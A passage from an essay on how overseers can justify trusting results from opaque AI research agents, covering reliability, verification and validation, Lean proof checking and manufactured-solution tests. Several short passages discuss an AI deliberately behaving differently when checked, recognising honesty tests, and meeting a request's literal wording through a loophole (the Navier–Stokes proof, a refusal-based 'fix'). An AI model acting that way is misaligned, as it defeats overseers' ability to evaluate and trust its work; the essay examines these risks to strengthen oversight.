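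A process's track record supports only the type of claim that people checked. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) argues that accurate predictions justify believing a model's next prediction but not a claim about how the phenomenon works. A model can predict outcomes from correlations that have nothing to do with their causes. Even a perfectly accurate description of how the model makes its predictions would not justify such a claim, because it would describe the model and not the world. An agent could therefore be very good at predicting which AI systems will pass an honesty test and still be wrong about why they pass.

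### The agent together with its checks

One reply to these difficulties is that the overseer should assess the whole system that delivers accepted results. An agent that produces many bad results does little harm if reviewers and automated tests stop most of them. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) takes this approach to predictions such as medical diagnoses, treating a person and an AI system that work together under a fixed procedure as one process. Its reliability is a property of the procedure as people use it over many cases, not of any single case.

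Good checks can make a large difference. Let *r* be the share of the agent's results that are right, *a* the share of right results that the checks accept, and *f* the share of wrong results that they accept by mistake. The share of accepted results that are right is then

*ra* / (*ra* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

If the agent is right 40% of the time and the checks accept 95% of correct results and 5% of wrong ones, about 93% of accepted results are correct. If the checks instead accept 20% of wrong results, the figure falls to 76%. The agent and checks together can thus be far more reliable than the agent alone, but only if the checks rarely accept wrong results.

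The overseer therefore needs to measure the parts separately. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) gives an example from Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks in a required order. GPT-4's initial plans were valid for 40 of 100 problems, so its estimated reliability as a planner was 0.40. When GPT-4 instead judges whether plans are valid, the relevant error rates are how often it accepts bad plans and how often it rejects good ones. The paper recommends recording each component's contribution before another component changes it. Otherwise, when the final result is good, the overseer may not notice that the planner is weak or that the checker does nothing.

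This reply answers part of Engelhardt's objection, because a fixed procedure can build a track record even though each result is new. But building that record requires cases where people eventually learn the right answer. For hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, nobody may know *f*, and the reviewers may share the agent's mistakes. Ferrario and colleagues also warn that people know little about how stable a team's performance is when the AI system changes. Treating the agent and its checks as one process does not remove the generality problem, because the overseer still has to decide which past cases resemble the new one.

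### Who answers for the result?

In *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, Koskinen (2023) objects to justifying belief by reliability alone. Researchers cannot check all of each other's work, so a biologist may have to accept a statistician's analysis without being able to repeat it. Many philosophers therefore think that science requires trust, which in this debate means more than expecting something to work. A colleague who fakes data betrays the people who trusted them, whereas a broken thermometer only disappoints its users because it was never responsible for anything.

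The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Scientists depend on work that they cannot check themselves.
2. This dependence is acceptable only if it rests on trust in people who can answer for the work.
3. An instrument fits this pattern when somebody understands how it works and takes responsibility for it, much as people who cross a bridge trust its engineers.
4. Nobody fully understands how many AI systems reach their results, and the systems cannot take responsibility themselves.
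5. So dependence on these systems does not fit the pattern that makes dependence acceptable in science.

Koskinen thinks Durán and Formanek describe scientists' actual practice well but fail to distinguish trust from reliance. Their tests may show that a system usually works, but still nobody understands it well enough to take full responsibility for it. For example, a small printed patch makes image classifiers label almost any scene as a toaster. Its creators found the weakness by experiment, and it was not entirely clear why the patch worked.

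Treating the researcher and the AI as a single agent does not clearly help justify belief in the result. Some philosophers allow such extended agents only if the human can monitor the rest of the system, which essential opacity prevents. Others drop this condition, but then the researcher would have to take responsibility for something they can neither follow nor monitor.

Premise 3 may be too strong. An engineer can answer for a simulation by showing that the team tested it properly, without knowing every step of the computation. A researcher could answer for an AI-produced result in the same way. In *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, Mo (2026) proposes that papers name the person responsible for verifying each AI contribution and that agents log their work automatically. Mo sees these logs as a technical substitute for the pressure that reputation and the threat of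 sanctions put on human researchers.

This would make careless checking riskier for the person whose name is on the paper, but it would not let them judge a result for which no good test exists. Someone who signs off on hundreds of unreadable results may also take the blame without providing real assurance. Accountability therefore works best alongside reliable tests, and Koskinen's argument is most persuasive where such tests are missing.

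### Judging the output and judging the process

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguishes output-focused evaluation from process-focused evaluation. For a string theory textbook, output-focused evaluation means working through its claims, while process-focused evaluation means considering the authors' reputation and the peer review behind the book. Most real judgements combine the two.

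The strength of an output as evidence can depend on who produced it. A detective may believe Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and Bob probably couldn't invent such a story. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same story would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a manager's code review may catch an employee's honest mistakes but miss bugs the employee hid on purpose. The review can still be good enough if the manager has other evidence that the employee isn't trying to hide anything.

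Carlsmith treats process-focused evaluation as a question about generalisation, namely whether an AI that does well where people can check its work will also do well where they can't. Suppose people can grade physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3. They can train an AI on problems of difficulty 1 and test it on difficulty 2. If it succeeds, this is some evidence that it would also succeed at difficulty 3. The method fails if the AI deliberately behaves differently when people can check. Evidence about the AI's internal workings could help rule this out.

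Some kinds of research need such evidence more than others. Carlsmith distinguishes work that improves a clear numerical score, "normal science" such as biology or mathematics, and conceptual research, where people mostly judge an argument by thinking it through. People have judged normal science well, thanks to experiments and formal methods, but have a much weaker record in conceptual fields such as philosophy. Much alignment research is empirical, and Carlsmith hopes to automate that part first and use it to develop better ways of evaluating the rest. This is more promising than asking people to judge everything directly, but it still depends on whether success in empirical research carries over to conceptual research.

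### How AI scientists reasoned in 2026

In April 2026, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, a team of chemists and materials researchers, published *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, an evaluation focused on the process research agents follow. They ran agents based on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. The team tested each model in two scaffolds, the software that gives a model its instructions and passes its commands to tools.

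Some tasks followed a clear sequence of steps, such as simulating molecules or operating an atomic force microscope. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses. In one, the agent had to identify unknown metal ions in a limited sample of solution by adding reagents, watching for colour changes and measuring acidity. The best agents scored nearly full marks on some of the step-by-step tasks. On the broadest versions of the ion task and of a task that involved identifying molecules from spectra, even the strongest combination of model and scaffold scored below 60%.

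The researchers then studied a sample of the agents' execution traces. They labelled steps such as stating a hypothesis, gathering evidence and changing a belief, and mapped how these steps were connected. In 68% of traces, an agent gathered evidence but didn't use it. In 53% it made a claim it never tested, and in 71% it never updated a belief. Agents revised a belief after contrary evidence in 26% of traces, and used several independent tests to check one hypothesis in only 7%.

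In a statistical analysis of which runs succeeded, the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation and the scaffold for only 1.5%. The team also gave agents part of the trace from an earlier successful run. One or two steps helped with a task such as building a machine-learning pipeline, but on the hypothesis-driven tasks agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. Success on those tasks was also hard to repeat. For the ion and spectra tasks, the probability that every attempt succeeded fell below 5% within four to six attempts.

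These results don't refute the idea of judging an agent together with its checks, because neither scaffold was an independent reviewer. Both mainly managed the interaction between the model and its tools. The figures also come from models that newer ones have since outperformed. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under study, labelled the traces. Its labels agreed with human experts' 95.7% of the time, but that comparison covered only 25 traces. A trace also contains what an agent wrote, which may differ from the computation that led to its answer.

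Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the process that produces such agents' results cannot justify them. A reliabilist would dispute this as a general claim. The agents ignored evidence more often in the step-by-step domains (82% of traces) than in the hypothesis-driven ones (60%), yet the step-by-step domains included the tasks they did best. If an agent nearly always completes a routine simulation correctly, its untidy reasoning is no reason to reject the result. Mo makes a similar point with the chemist August Kekulé, who said that the structure of benzene came to him in a dream. Chemists could accept the idea because they had other evidence for it.

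On the hardest hypothesis-driven tasks, the two views agree, because the agents were wrong too often to count as reliable by Goldman's standard either. The traces matter most when an agent has a good score but nobody can check its next result. If the agent reached its earlier answers by testing hypotheses and responding to contrary evidence, the overseer has some reason to expect it to notice when a new problem is different. The overseer has much less reason to expect this if the agent ignored the evidence and still got the answers right.

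## Correct working and the right question: verification and validation

A research agent can reason carefully but answer the wrong question, or make a mistake while working on the right one. Computational engineers check for these failures separately, using validation for the first and verification for the second. Roache (1998), in *Verification of Codes and Calculations*, describes verification as "solving the equations right" and validation as "solving the right equations". Most dictionaries give the two words the same meaning, as the NPARC Alliance's *Glossary of Verification and Validation Terms* points out, so engineers had to agree on technical definitions.

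### Checking the code and checking the run

Some programs for simulating airflow treat air as incompressible, which is a good approximation at low speeds. Such a program may solve its equations almost perfectly and still give useless results for a spacecraft re-entering the atmosphere at twenty times the speed of sound. The program has passed verification, but that calculation fails validation. Roache concludes that engineers can validate a calculation, or a range of calculations, but not a program as such.

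Verification also has two parts, which Oberkampf and Trucano (2002), in *Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics*, call code verification and solution verification. Code verification tests the program itself. As the grid gets finer, the program's output should approach the exact solution of its equations at the rate that theory predicts. If *h* is the width of a cell, the error should be roughly

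*C* *h*^*p*,

where *C* is a constant and *p* is the order of accuracy. Halving the cells of a second-order program (*p* = 2) should divide the error by four. To see whether it does, engineers need a problem with a known exact solution, and they sometimes construct one for the purpose.

Roache treats the program as a black box in this test and considers reading its source code neither necessary nor sufficient for verification. This is encouraging for an overseer because the test works just as well on code that nobody understands.

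Solution verification estimates the error in one particular run. Passing every test does not establish how large a program's error will be on a new problem. Suppose a second-order program predicts a peak temperature of 412 degrees on one grid and 403 degrees on a grid with cells half as wide. If the error on the finer grid is *e*, the error on the coarser one should be about 4*e*. The difference of 9 degrees is 3*e*, so *e* is about 3 degrees and the exact solution is near 400. The estimate is good only if both grids are fine enough for the error to follow this pattern.

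Roache complains that customers expect a "really good code" to spare them this work. An overseer could make the same mistake with a research agent that has an excellent record. The overseer can learn little from that record about the error in today's experiment. The agent can estimate that error in part by repeating the experiment with other random seeds.

Roache also lists five places where errors arise when people test a flow program: writing the code, writing its instructions, setting up the problem, programming the test case and interpreting the results. The first two are the programmer's responsibility and the other three are the user's. Thorough code verification removes only the programmer's errors. A research agent is often both programmer and user, so testing its code misses many of the mistakes it could make.

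### Can anyone validate a model of nature?

According to Oberkampf and Trucano (2007), in *Verification and Validation Benchmarks*, these methods have fundamentally improved the credibility of simulations in fields such as nuclear reactor safety and underground nuclear waste storage. Waste storage was also a main concern of the best-known critics of the two terms. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, argued that nobody can verify or validate a model of a natural system. They feared that officials would use these words to assure the public that a waste site was safe. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

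1. To verify a model is to show that it is true.
2. People can do this only in a closed system, where they have established every component independently and know it to be correct. Formal logic and mathematics are closed systems.
3. Models of natural systems are open. A groundwater model, for example, needs to know how easily water flows through the rock everywhere, but geologists can measure this in only a few places, and their measurements rest on further assumptions.
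4. So nobody can verify a model of a natural system.
5. Agreement with observations does not solve the problem, because a different model could have produced the same output, or two errors could have cancelled.
6. So agreement can only partly confirm the model.

Oreskes and colleagues illustrate the fallacy of affirming the consequent with the sentence "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." Finding the writer at home revising does not prove that it is raining, since the writer may have stayed in despite beautiful weather. For the same reasons, they reject validation in the US Department of Energy's sense of showing that a model represents the real processes accurately. They do accept that a model becomes more probable as it agrees with more observations of more kinds.

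Roache called this "worthless semantics and effete philosophizing" and accused the critics of having no intuitive concept of error tolerance, range of applicability or common sense. Modellers who speak of validation usually mean that a model is accurate enough for a stated use. An engineer can validate a model of a bridge by showing that it predicts the sag to within a millimetre under the loads the bridge will carry, even though the model is false in many details. Rykiel (1996) found a similar dispute among ecologists, some of whom considered validation essential and others impossible.

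The modellers' definition answers the first premise, because it says a model can be validated without being true, but it does not answer the fifth. A small error in the inputs may have no visible effect over the decades for which people have data, but a large effect over the far longer period for which the waste must stay contained. The reply is therefore stronger for uses that people can test directly, such as the bridge, than for the waste site.

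Oreskes and colleagues remarked in passing that the same was no doubt true of many "artificial intelligence models". A claim that a language model is honest concerns an open system, because the developer cannot list every user and situation the model will meet. A model could score highly on an honesty test because it is honest, because its tone is cautious or because it recognises the test. An overseer can at least insist on the modellers' own standard, which is to state a tolerance and a use. "The model gave a false answer to fewer than 1% of medical questions like these" meets that standard, but "validated as honest" does not.

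### When two errors cancel

Roache wants engineers to finish verifying a program before they compare its output with experiments. The philosopher Eric Winsberg doubts that they can usually separate the two steps. Modellers of complicated systems often cannot show separately that they chose good equations and that the computer solved them accurately. They adjust the equations and the numerical methods together until the results look right, so a good match supports the combination rather than either one alone.

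In the experiment, the rod might make a hole 7 mm deep in the aluminium plate. The model ignores the strength of the metal, so an exact solution of its equations might give 8 mm. If the error from the coarse grid happens to reduce this by 1 mm, the simulation matches the experiment. A finer grid brings the output closer to 8 mm, so solving the equations more accurately makes the match worse. An analyst who looks only at the match may go back to the coarse grid.

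A grid test would expose the problem, because it would reveal the missing millimetre without using experimental data, so the two activities are separable when the analyst can do enough runs. Even Roache admits that some cases fall in between. A program with simplified flow equations may agree with one that solves the full equations, which suggests that the simplification is harmless. Roache proposes calling this comparison "justification". It goes beyond verification but isn't validation, because both programs may contain the same poor model of turbulence.

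Errors can cancel in an agent's experiments too. A benchmark might wrongly give credit for refusing to answer, while a bug in the scoring script discards some of the refusals. The final score may then agree with earlier studies. If the overseer has told the agent to reproduce those studies, the agent has little reason to look for the bug, because fixing only the bug would move the score away from theirs. The overseer should therefore have the code tested on small cases with obvious answers before anyone judges whether the headline result is plausible.

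### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematics is one of the closed systems in which Oreskes and colleagues think verification is possible. Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people or AI systems write mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check. A simple example is the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even.

1. The user writes the definitions and the statement in Lean's language. A number *n* is even if there is a whole number *k* such that *n* = 2*k*. The statement is that if *m* and *n* are even, then so is *m* + *n*.
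2. A person or an AI writes a proof, usually with the help of tactics, which are commands that make Lean search for the detailed steps.
3. Lean turns this into a fully explicit proof. Since *m* = 2*a* and *n* = 2*b* for some *a* and *b*, the proof supplies *a* + *b* as the required *k* and cites the rule that 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*).
4. The kernel, a comparatively small program at the centre of Lean, checks the explicit proof against the rules of Lean's logic. It accepts the proof only if every step follows and the conclusion is exactly the statement.

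The kernel does this by treating each statement as a type, like the types for numbers and text in an ordinary programming language. A proof of a statement is an object of that statement's type, so checking the proof means checking that it has the right type.

This design greatly reduces what the overseer has to trust. The tactics may be full of bugs and the AI may be guessing, but the kernel should reject a wrong proof. How the AI reasons then matters very little. It also doesn't matter that developers trained the AI to pass the kernel's check, as long as the check accepts only correct proofs.

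If the kernel is sound and accepts a proof, the statement follows from Lean's axioms and the user's definitions. Users still have to check for added axioms and for the keyword "sorry", which tells Lean to accept a gap. Lean's *Comparator* checks a submitted proof against a statement fixed in advance, so the prover cannot change the theorem without being noticed. It can also run a second, independently written kernel, nanoda.

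The kernel itself can have bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance and without any "sorry". The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. The disproof exploited a flaw in the kernel, according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026), by Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", from which anyone could prove any statement. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report. According to the Lean (2026) release notes, nanoda did not have the same bug, but Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both the kernel's bug and a different one in nanoda.

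A second checker therefore helps less against an adversary than against accidental errors. Another precaution is to prove that the kernel works. *Lean4Lean* (2024) does this for parts of the kernel, and also uncovered a separate soundness bug. But the proof is written in Lean, so some of the regress from retrospective reliability chains remains.

In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes theorems that Lean has checked but calls this basically an appeal to authority. Friedman would claim to know a result only after studying it and becoming personally convinced. A reliabilist would require less. The same Lean kernel has checked a vast number of proofs, and many people try to break it, so it has a track record that a program written for a single experiment lacks.

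### Does the formal statement mean what people meant?

Even a perfect kernel would not know what theorem the user had in mind. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy

*a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n*

when *n* is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a two-line version that looks right but is false. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the faulty statement as meaningful, although nobody could prove it.

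A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because the weaker statement may have a proof. If the user accidentally adds a condition that no number satisfies, the theorem becomes trivially true and the kernel will accept a one-line proof. Only a reader who compares the formal statement with the intended one can notice the mistake.

Sometimes the formal code does not contain the main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. Xena reports that in around 38 of those cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main result in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily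 assume that the code covered that paper's main theorem.

For a Lean expert, comparing the statements usually takes little effort. It takes far more when the necessary definitions are missing from Lean's standard library, which human experts check carefully. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 additional lines of code. An overseer who checks the statement to avoid reading a long proof may still have to read that code.

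### What checking exposed in a 15,000-page proof

The classification of finite simple groups is a good test of what formal checking adds, because mathematicians have relied on it for decades. A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and reversed, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The classification proves that every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

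On 26 October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a complete Lean version. Its staff directed dozens of AI agents that produced about 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). Most of the errors they found in the published arguments were minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries and missing hypotheses, but in 34 places they had to depart from the published record in a noteworthy way.

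The most substantial error concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, calls a key theorem in the classification. The theorem is true, but its published proof was wrong. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, describes how Axiom proved the theorem by another route. After decades of expert reading, the classification was true but its proof still contained a wrong step. This suggests that the mathematicians had good judgement about what was true, but that peer review is a less reliable way to check every line.

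The Lean version also has an unchecked part. Xena points out that the final statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in an AI-generated library, including definitions of the sporadic groups. The blog's author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully, and considers Axiom's proof itself the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

The proof partly checks the definitions it relies on. If a faulty definition had left a real simple group off the list, the statement that every finite simple group is on the list would be false, and Axiom could not have proved it. But the statement would remain true if a definition let in too much and made the list too long, so people still need to read the definitions. A group theorist who knows Lean could do that, and it is a much smaller job than reading 43.1 million lines.

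Rerunning the computer's part of the check also takes computing resources. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and Xena's author ran out of memory trying to compile it. The proof later compiled on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory that Anthropic lent the author.

### Which Navier–Stokes problem did OpenAI solve?

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density, the main one is

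∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* = *ν*∆*u* − ∇*p* + *f*,

where *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* is the pressure (divided by the density), *ν* measures viscosity and *f* is an external force such as gravity. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for an answer.

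*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, which OpenAI published on 8 September 2026, gives a proof that a flow can blow up. The fluid starts at rest and moves under a smooth external force. A vortex forms, then shrinks and stretches as it spins ever faster. Its energy stays finite, and the large terms in the equation cancel so precisely that the force remains smooth. The group that found the proof included about 10,000 AI agents and took 88 hours from the launch of the first agents. GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI had already released, took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version.

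The controversy is about the force *f*. The Clay Institute's official description of the problem lists four statements, and proving any one of them settles the prize question. Statement A is that every suitable smooth starting flow stays smooth forever if *f* = 0. Statement C is that some smooth starting flow and some smooth force *f* lead to a breakdown. Statements B and D are the corresponding claims for flows that repeat in space. OpenAI proved C and D, but A and C could both be true, because C allows a force and A does not.

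Howlett reported in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (Scientific American, 21 September) that most experts wanted to know whether a fluid's own motion, without an external force, could make it blow up. The mathematician Luis Silvestre told Howlett that the Clay problem was settled but that "the most important problem is unsolved". A few days earlier, three mathematicians had proved that OpenAI's method cannot be extended to flows without a force, because the blow-up disappears when the force is removed. Diego Córdoba, who had helped develop the approach with an external force, defended it by arguing that every known fluid is subject to some force. However, the force in OpenAI's proof is highly contrived and unlike anything in nature.

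Howlett says the AI found and exploited a loophole. In OpenAI's account, the choice looks less like the AI's own, since the company assigned all four statements to separate groups of agents and the Clay Institute had accepted C as an answer for 26 years. The loophole was in the official statement, and experts apparently saw little need to close it while they expected people to work mainly on the version that interested them. Such gaps matter much more when an AI searches through every permitted version and takes the wording literally.

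The proof therefore passes verification and answers the question the Clay Institute wrote down, but not the one most specialists wanted answered, and no further checking could change that. An overseer who asks a research agent for "a method that lowers the rate of deceptive answers" runs the same risk, because the agent may find a method that meets the written request by making the model refuse more questions. Experts could reduce the risk by listing beforehand which technically correct answers would disappoint them, although they may not think of them all.

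### When the written proof and the checked proof differ

OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof as a paper for people to read and as Lean code for the kernel to check. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares passages of the two and finds that they do not always contain the same argument.

They first show with a school-level example how this can happen. The polynomial

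*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1

is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof of this fact, which factorised the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². That cannot be right, since it gives −1 at *x* = 0, where *p* equals 1. Asked to write the argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and produced a valid proof. Lean's approval was deserved, but it told the user nothing about the original argument. An AI that keeps revising its Lean code until the kernel accepts it has every reason to replace a bad step with a good one.

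One mismatch between the paper and the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof is in a lemma about reversing a certain kind of differentiation. Applying this reversal to a function *F* on a two-dimensional periodic surface gives a new function, and the lemma limits the size of that function and its first *m* derivatives. The paper's limit depends on the first *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*, but the limit in the closest Lean theorem depends on the first *m* + 5. The difference comes from an infinite sum over frequencies *k*. Its terms shrink like 1/(1 + |*k*|)³ in the paper, whereas the Lean proof uses one more derivative to make them shrink like 1/(1 + |*k*|)⁴.

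In two dimensions such a sum is finite for any power above 2, so the paper's less demanding version also looks fine, though Lean has not checked it. A second mismatch is harder to assess. The paper and the Lean code use different methods to reach different upper bounds for a term involving pressure, and neither bound obviously follows from the other.

Bastounis and colleagues argue that the paper still needs ordinary peer review, though they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct and do not claim that the written proof is wrong. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than deciding whether any given program halts. This rules out a perfect translator for every text, but people can still compare two versions of a particular lemma, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

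Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used one AI agent to compare selected parts of the Lean code for Anthropic's proof with the papers it is based on, and a second agent to challenge the first one's findings. The final theorem matches, but some intermediate results cover only the special cases that the proof needs, or use different definitions. None of the differences that Asher investigated turned out to be a mathematical error.

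How much these mismatches matter depends on what the reader uses. Someone who needs only the final theorem can rely on the Lean code once people have confirmed that it states the intended theorem. Someone who builds on a lemma from the written paper, or reads the paper to learn why the theorem is true, has no such assurance. Similarly, an agent's experiment code may run correctly and produce the reported score while the paper describes a slightly different method. An overseer who reads only the paper would then approve a method that the code did not use.

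## Tests against known answers

Running code on a problem with a known answer shows what the code does, even if the paper describes something else. In Engelhardt's example, a student who wants to simulate a ball's path through air first leaves out air resistance, so that the exact path is a parabola. The student adds air resistance only after the program gets the parabola right.

### Problems that somebody has already solved

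Engineers have traditionally compared simulations with analytic solutions, which are exact answers written as formulas. The comparison takes little work, but few complicated equations have exact solutions, and those that exist often involve drastic simplifications. Roy's *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation* gives the example of Couette flow, the flow between two parallel plates when one slides past the other. The fluid's speed rises in a straight line from the still plate to the moving one. In the equation, viscosity multiplies the second derivative of the speed, which is zero for a straight line. A program that multiplied the viscosity term by the wrong number would therefore still produce the right line.

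Roache (2019) writes in *The Method of Manufactured Solutions for Code Verification* that some early and misleading claims about the accuracy of commercial flow programs relied on Couette flow and similarly simple cases. Harder problems have few exact solutions to test against. *Code-Verification Techniques for Hypersonic Reacting Flows in Thermochemical Nonequilibrium* (2020) reports that, for air flowing around a vehicle at hypersonic speed, exact solutions cover only a small part of the cases that engineers need to simulate.

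### Choosing the answer first

The method of manufactured solutions avoids this shortage by having the tester first pick a formula for the answer, then put it into the equation to work out which problem has that answer.

A simple case is the equation

−*u*″(*x*) = *f*(*x*) for *x* between 0 and 1,

with *u* = 0 at both ends. It could describe the steady temperature of a thin rod that is heated along its length while its ends stay cold. Suppose the tester chooses *u* = sin(π*x*), which is zero at both ends. Differentiating twice gives *u*″ = −π² sin(π*x*), so the matching heat source is *f* = π² sin(π*x*). The program receives *f* and the two end values, and has to recover the sine curve.

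The program divides the rod into steps of width *h* and replaces the second derivative with a central difference:

−(*u*(*x* + *h*) − 2*u*(*x*) + *u*(*x* − *h*)) / *h*² = *f*(*x*).

With *h* = 0.1 this gives nine equations for the nine interior points. The largest error is in the middle of the rod, where the program returns 1.0083 and the right answer is 1. The scheme is second-order, so halving the step should divide the error by about four. If *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the errors at steps *h*₁ and *h*₂, the observed order of accuracy is

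*p* = ln(*E*₁/*E*₂) / ln(*h*₁/*h*₂).

| Step *h* | Largest error | Observed order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0083 | |
| 0.05 | 0.0021 | about 2 |
| 0.025 | 0.0005 | about 2 |

The program passes. The same method works for equations that are much harder to solve directly. If the equation were −*u*″ + *u*³ = *f*, the tester could keep the same *u* and add sin³(π*x*) to *f*. The manufactured problem need not resemble anything in nature, because the test checks only whether the program solves its equations.

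An observed order of 1 would mean that the program still approaches the right answer, but more slowly than it should. Suppose the problem fixes the slope of *u* at the left end instead of its value, and the programmer computes that slope as (*u*(*h*) − *u*(0))/*h*. The error of this formula shrinks only in proportion to *h*. If the tester chooses *u* = *e*^*x*, the largest error in the whole solution is about 0.052 at step 0.1 and 0.026 at step 0.05, so using the formula at one boundary point lowers the order throughout the solution. Roache reports the same effect in larger programs. A low order usually indicates a coding mistake, though sometimes the theoretical prediction was wrong.

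If the chosen answer were *u* = sin(π*x*), the faulty program would still show an order of 2, because the largest part of the slope formula's error is proportional to *u*″ at the left end, and *u*″ is zero there. Roy therefore advises testers to choose smooth functions whose derivatives do not vanish.

Some bugs cause an error that doesn't shrink as the grid is refined. If a bug made every value of the original program's output 0.1% too large, the error at step 0.1 would be 0.0093 instead of 0.0083, which few people would question. On finer grids the error would level off near 0.001 and the observed order would fall towards zero. This is why Roy ranks checks of a program from least to most rigorous as an expert's opinion of the output, a small error on one grid, an error that shrinks, and an error that shrinks at the predicted rate. Refining the grid also helps when nobody knows the answer,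 but then it can show only that the output settles on a value, possibly the wrong one.

### How much the method catches

Some of the first code that Roache and Stanly Steinberg tested this way, in 1984, was written by symbolic algebra software. Roache says nobody could have checked the roughly 1,800 lines of dense Fortran by reading them, yet the test verified the code convincingly.

In *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (2000), Salari and Knupp tried the method on planted mistakes. Knupp secretly introduced mistakes into a flow program that Salari had written and verified, and Salari then tested 21 versions, including a placebo with no mistake. According to Roache, the tests caught all ten mistakes that would have affected the accuracy of the solution. The tests missed several others, as expected, because those mistakes did not change the order of accuracy. A mistake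 that only slows a program down, for example, does not change its answers.

Krueger, Mousseau and Hassan point out in *Local Truncation Error-Informed Code Verification* that the method also misses a coding error that shrinks at the same rate as the numerical method's own error. Tests with smooth formulas also reveal little about how a program handles sudden jumps, such as the shock waves in the aluminium plate. Roy called this an open research issue in 2004, and by 2019 Roache could cite several techniques for it. Even so, few methods for checking opaque work have been tested in a blind trial this clear. The method succeeded there because a theory predicted exactly how the error should behave, and an overseer who tests a research agent rarely has anything comparable.

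### Simulations that research agents set up

Engineers at Idaho National Laboratory have used manufactured solutions to test MOOSEnger, an AI agent that writes input files for their MOOSE software from requests in ordinary language. MOOSE simulates coupled physical processes, such as heat and stress in a reactor, and each input file describes a problem to simulate. The test is therefore meant to catch mistakes in setting up the problem, which testing the MOOSE code itself would miss.

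In *MOOSEnger*, Li, Miller and colleagues (2026) first measured how often AI-generated simulation files ran. On 200 requests, GPT-5.2 alone produced a working file 5% of the time. Adding MOOSEnger's documentation search, automatic checks and repair loop raised this to 89.5%. But a simulation can run with the wrong equation, so the team added ten problems with manufactured solutions, including heat flow, elasticity and fluid flow. The agent, now running on the smaller model Gemma 4 31B, received the equation, the source term and the boundary conditions, and had to choose the grid and build the file.

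Eight of the ten files ran and met the accuracy limit. In one of the two that failed, the agent had misconfigured a condition that fixes the average of the solution, and the solver stopped without a solution after 50 iterations. In the other, a fluid-flow problem, the agent had entered the names of functions where MOOSE required numbers. A language model that read the files to judge whether they matched the requests had passed all ten, so reading them was a weaker check than running them.

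The accuracy test was fairly lenient, allowing a root-mean-square error of up to 0.1. The exact solution to the steady diffusion problem has a root-mean-square size of 0.5, so an output 15% too large everywhere would have passed. The actual errors were far smaller, at most 0.023 in the eight cases that passed. But Li and colleagues used only one grid for each problem, so they could not measure the observed order, which they plan to do next. Both failures were crashes that any user would have noticed, so the ten cases give little evidence of how well the test catches files that run smoothly but give wrong answers.

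*A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (Yang, 2026) addresses such silent failures. In Yang's system, one agent turns a request into a precise specification, another writes and runs the code, and a Judge checks the work of both. Before the code runs, the Judge checks, for example, that the units agree, that the problem has a unique and stable solution, and that the numerical method will converge. Afterwards, it looks for violations of physical laws, such as mass that appears from nowhere.

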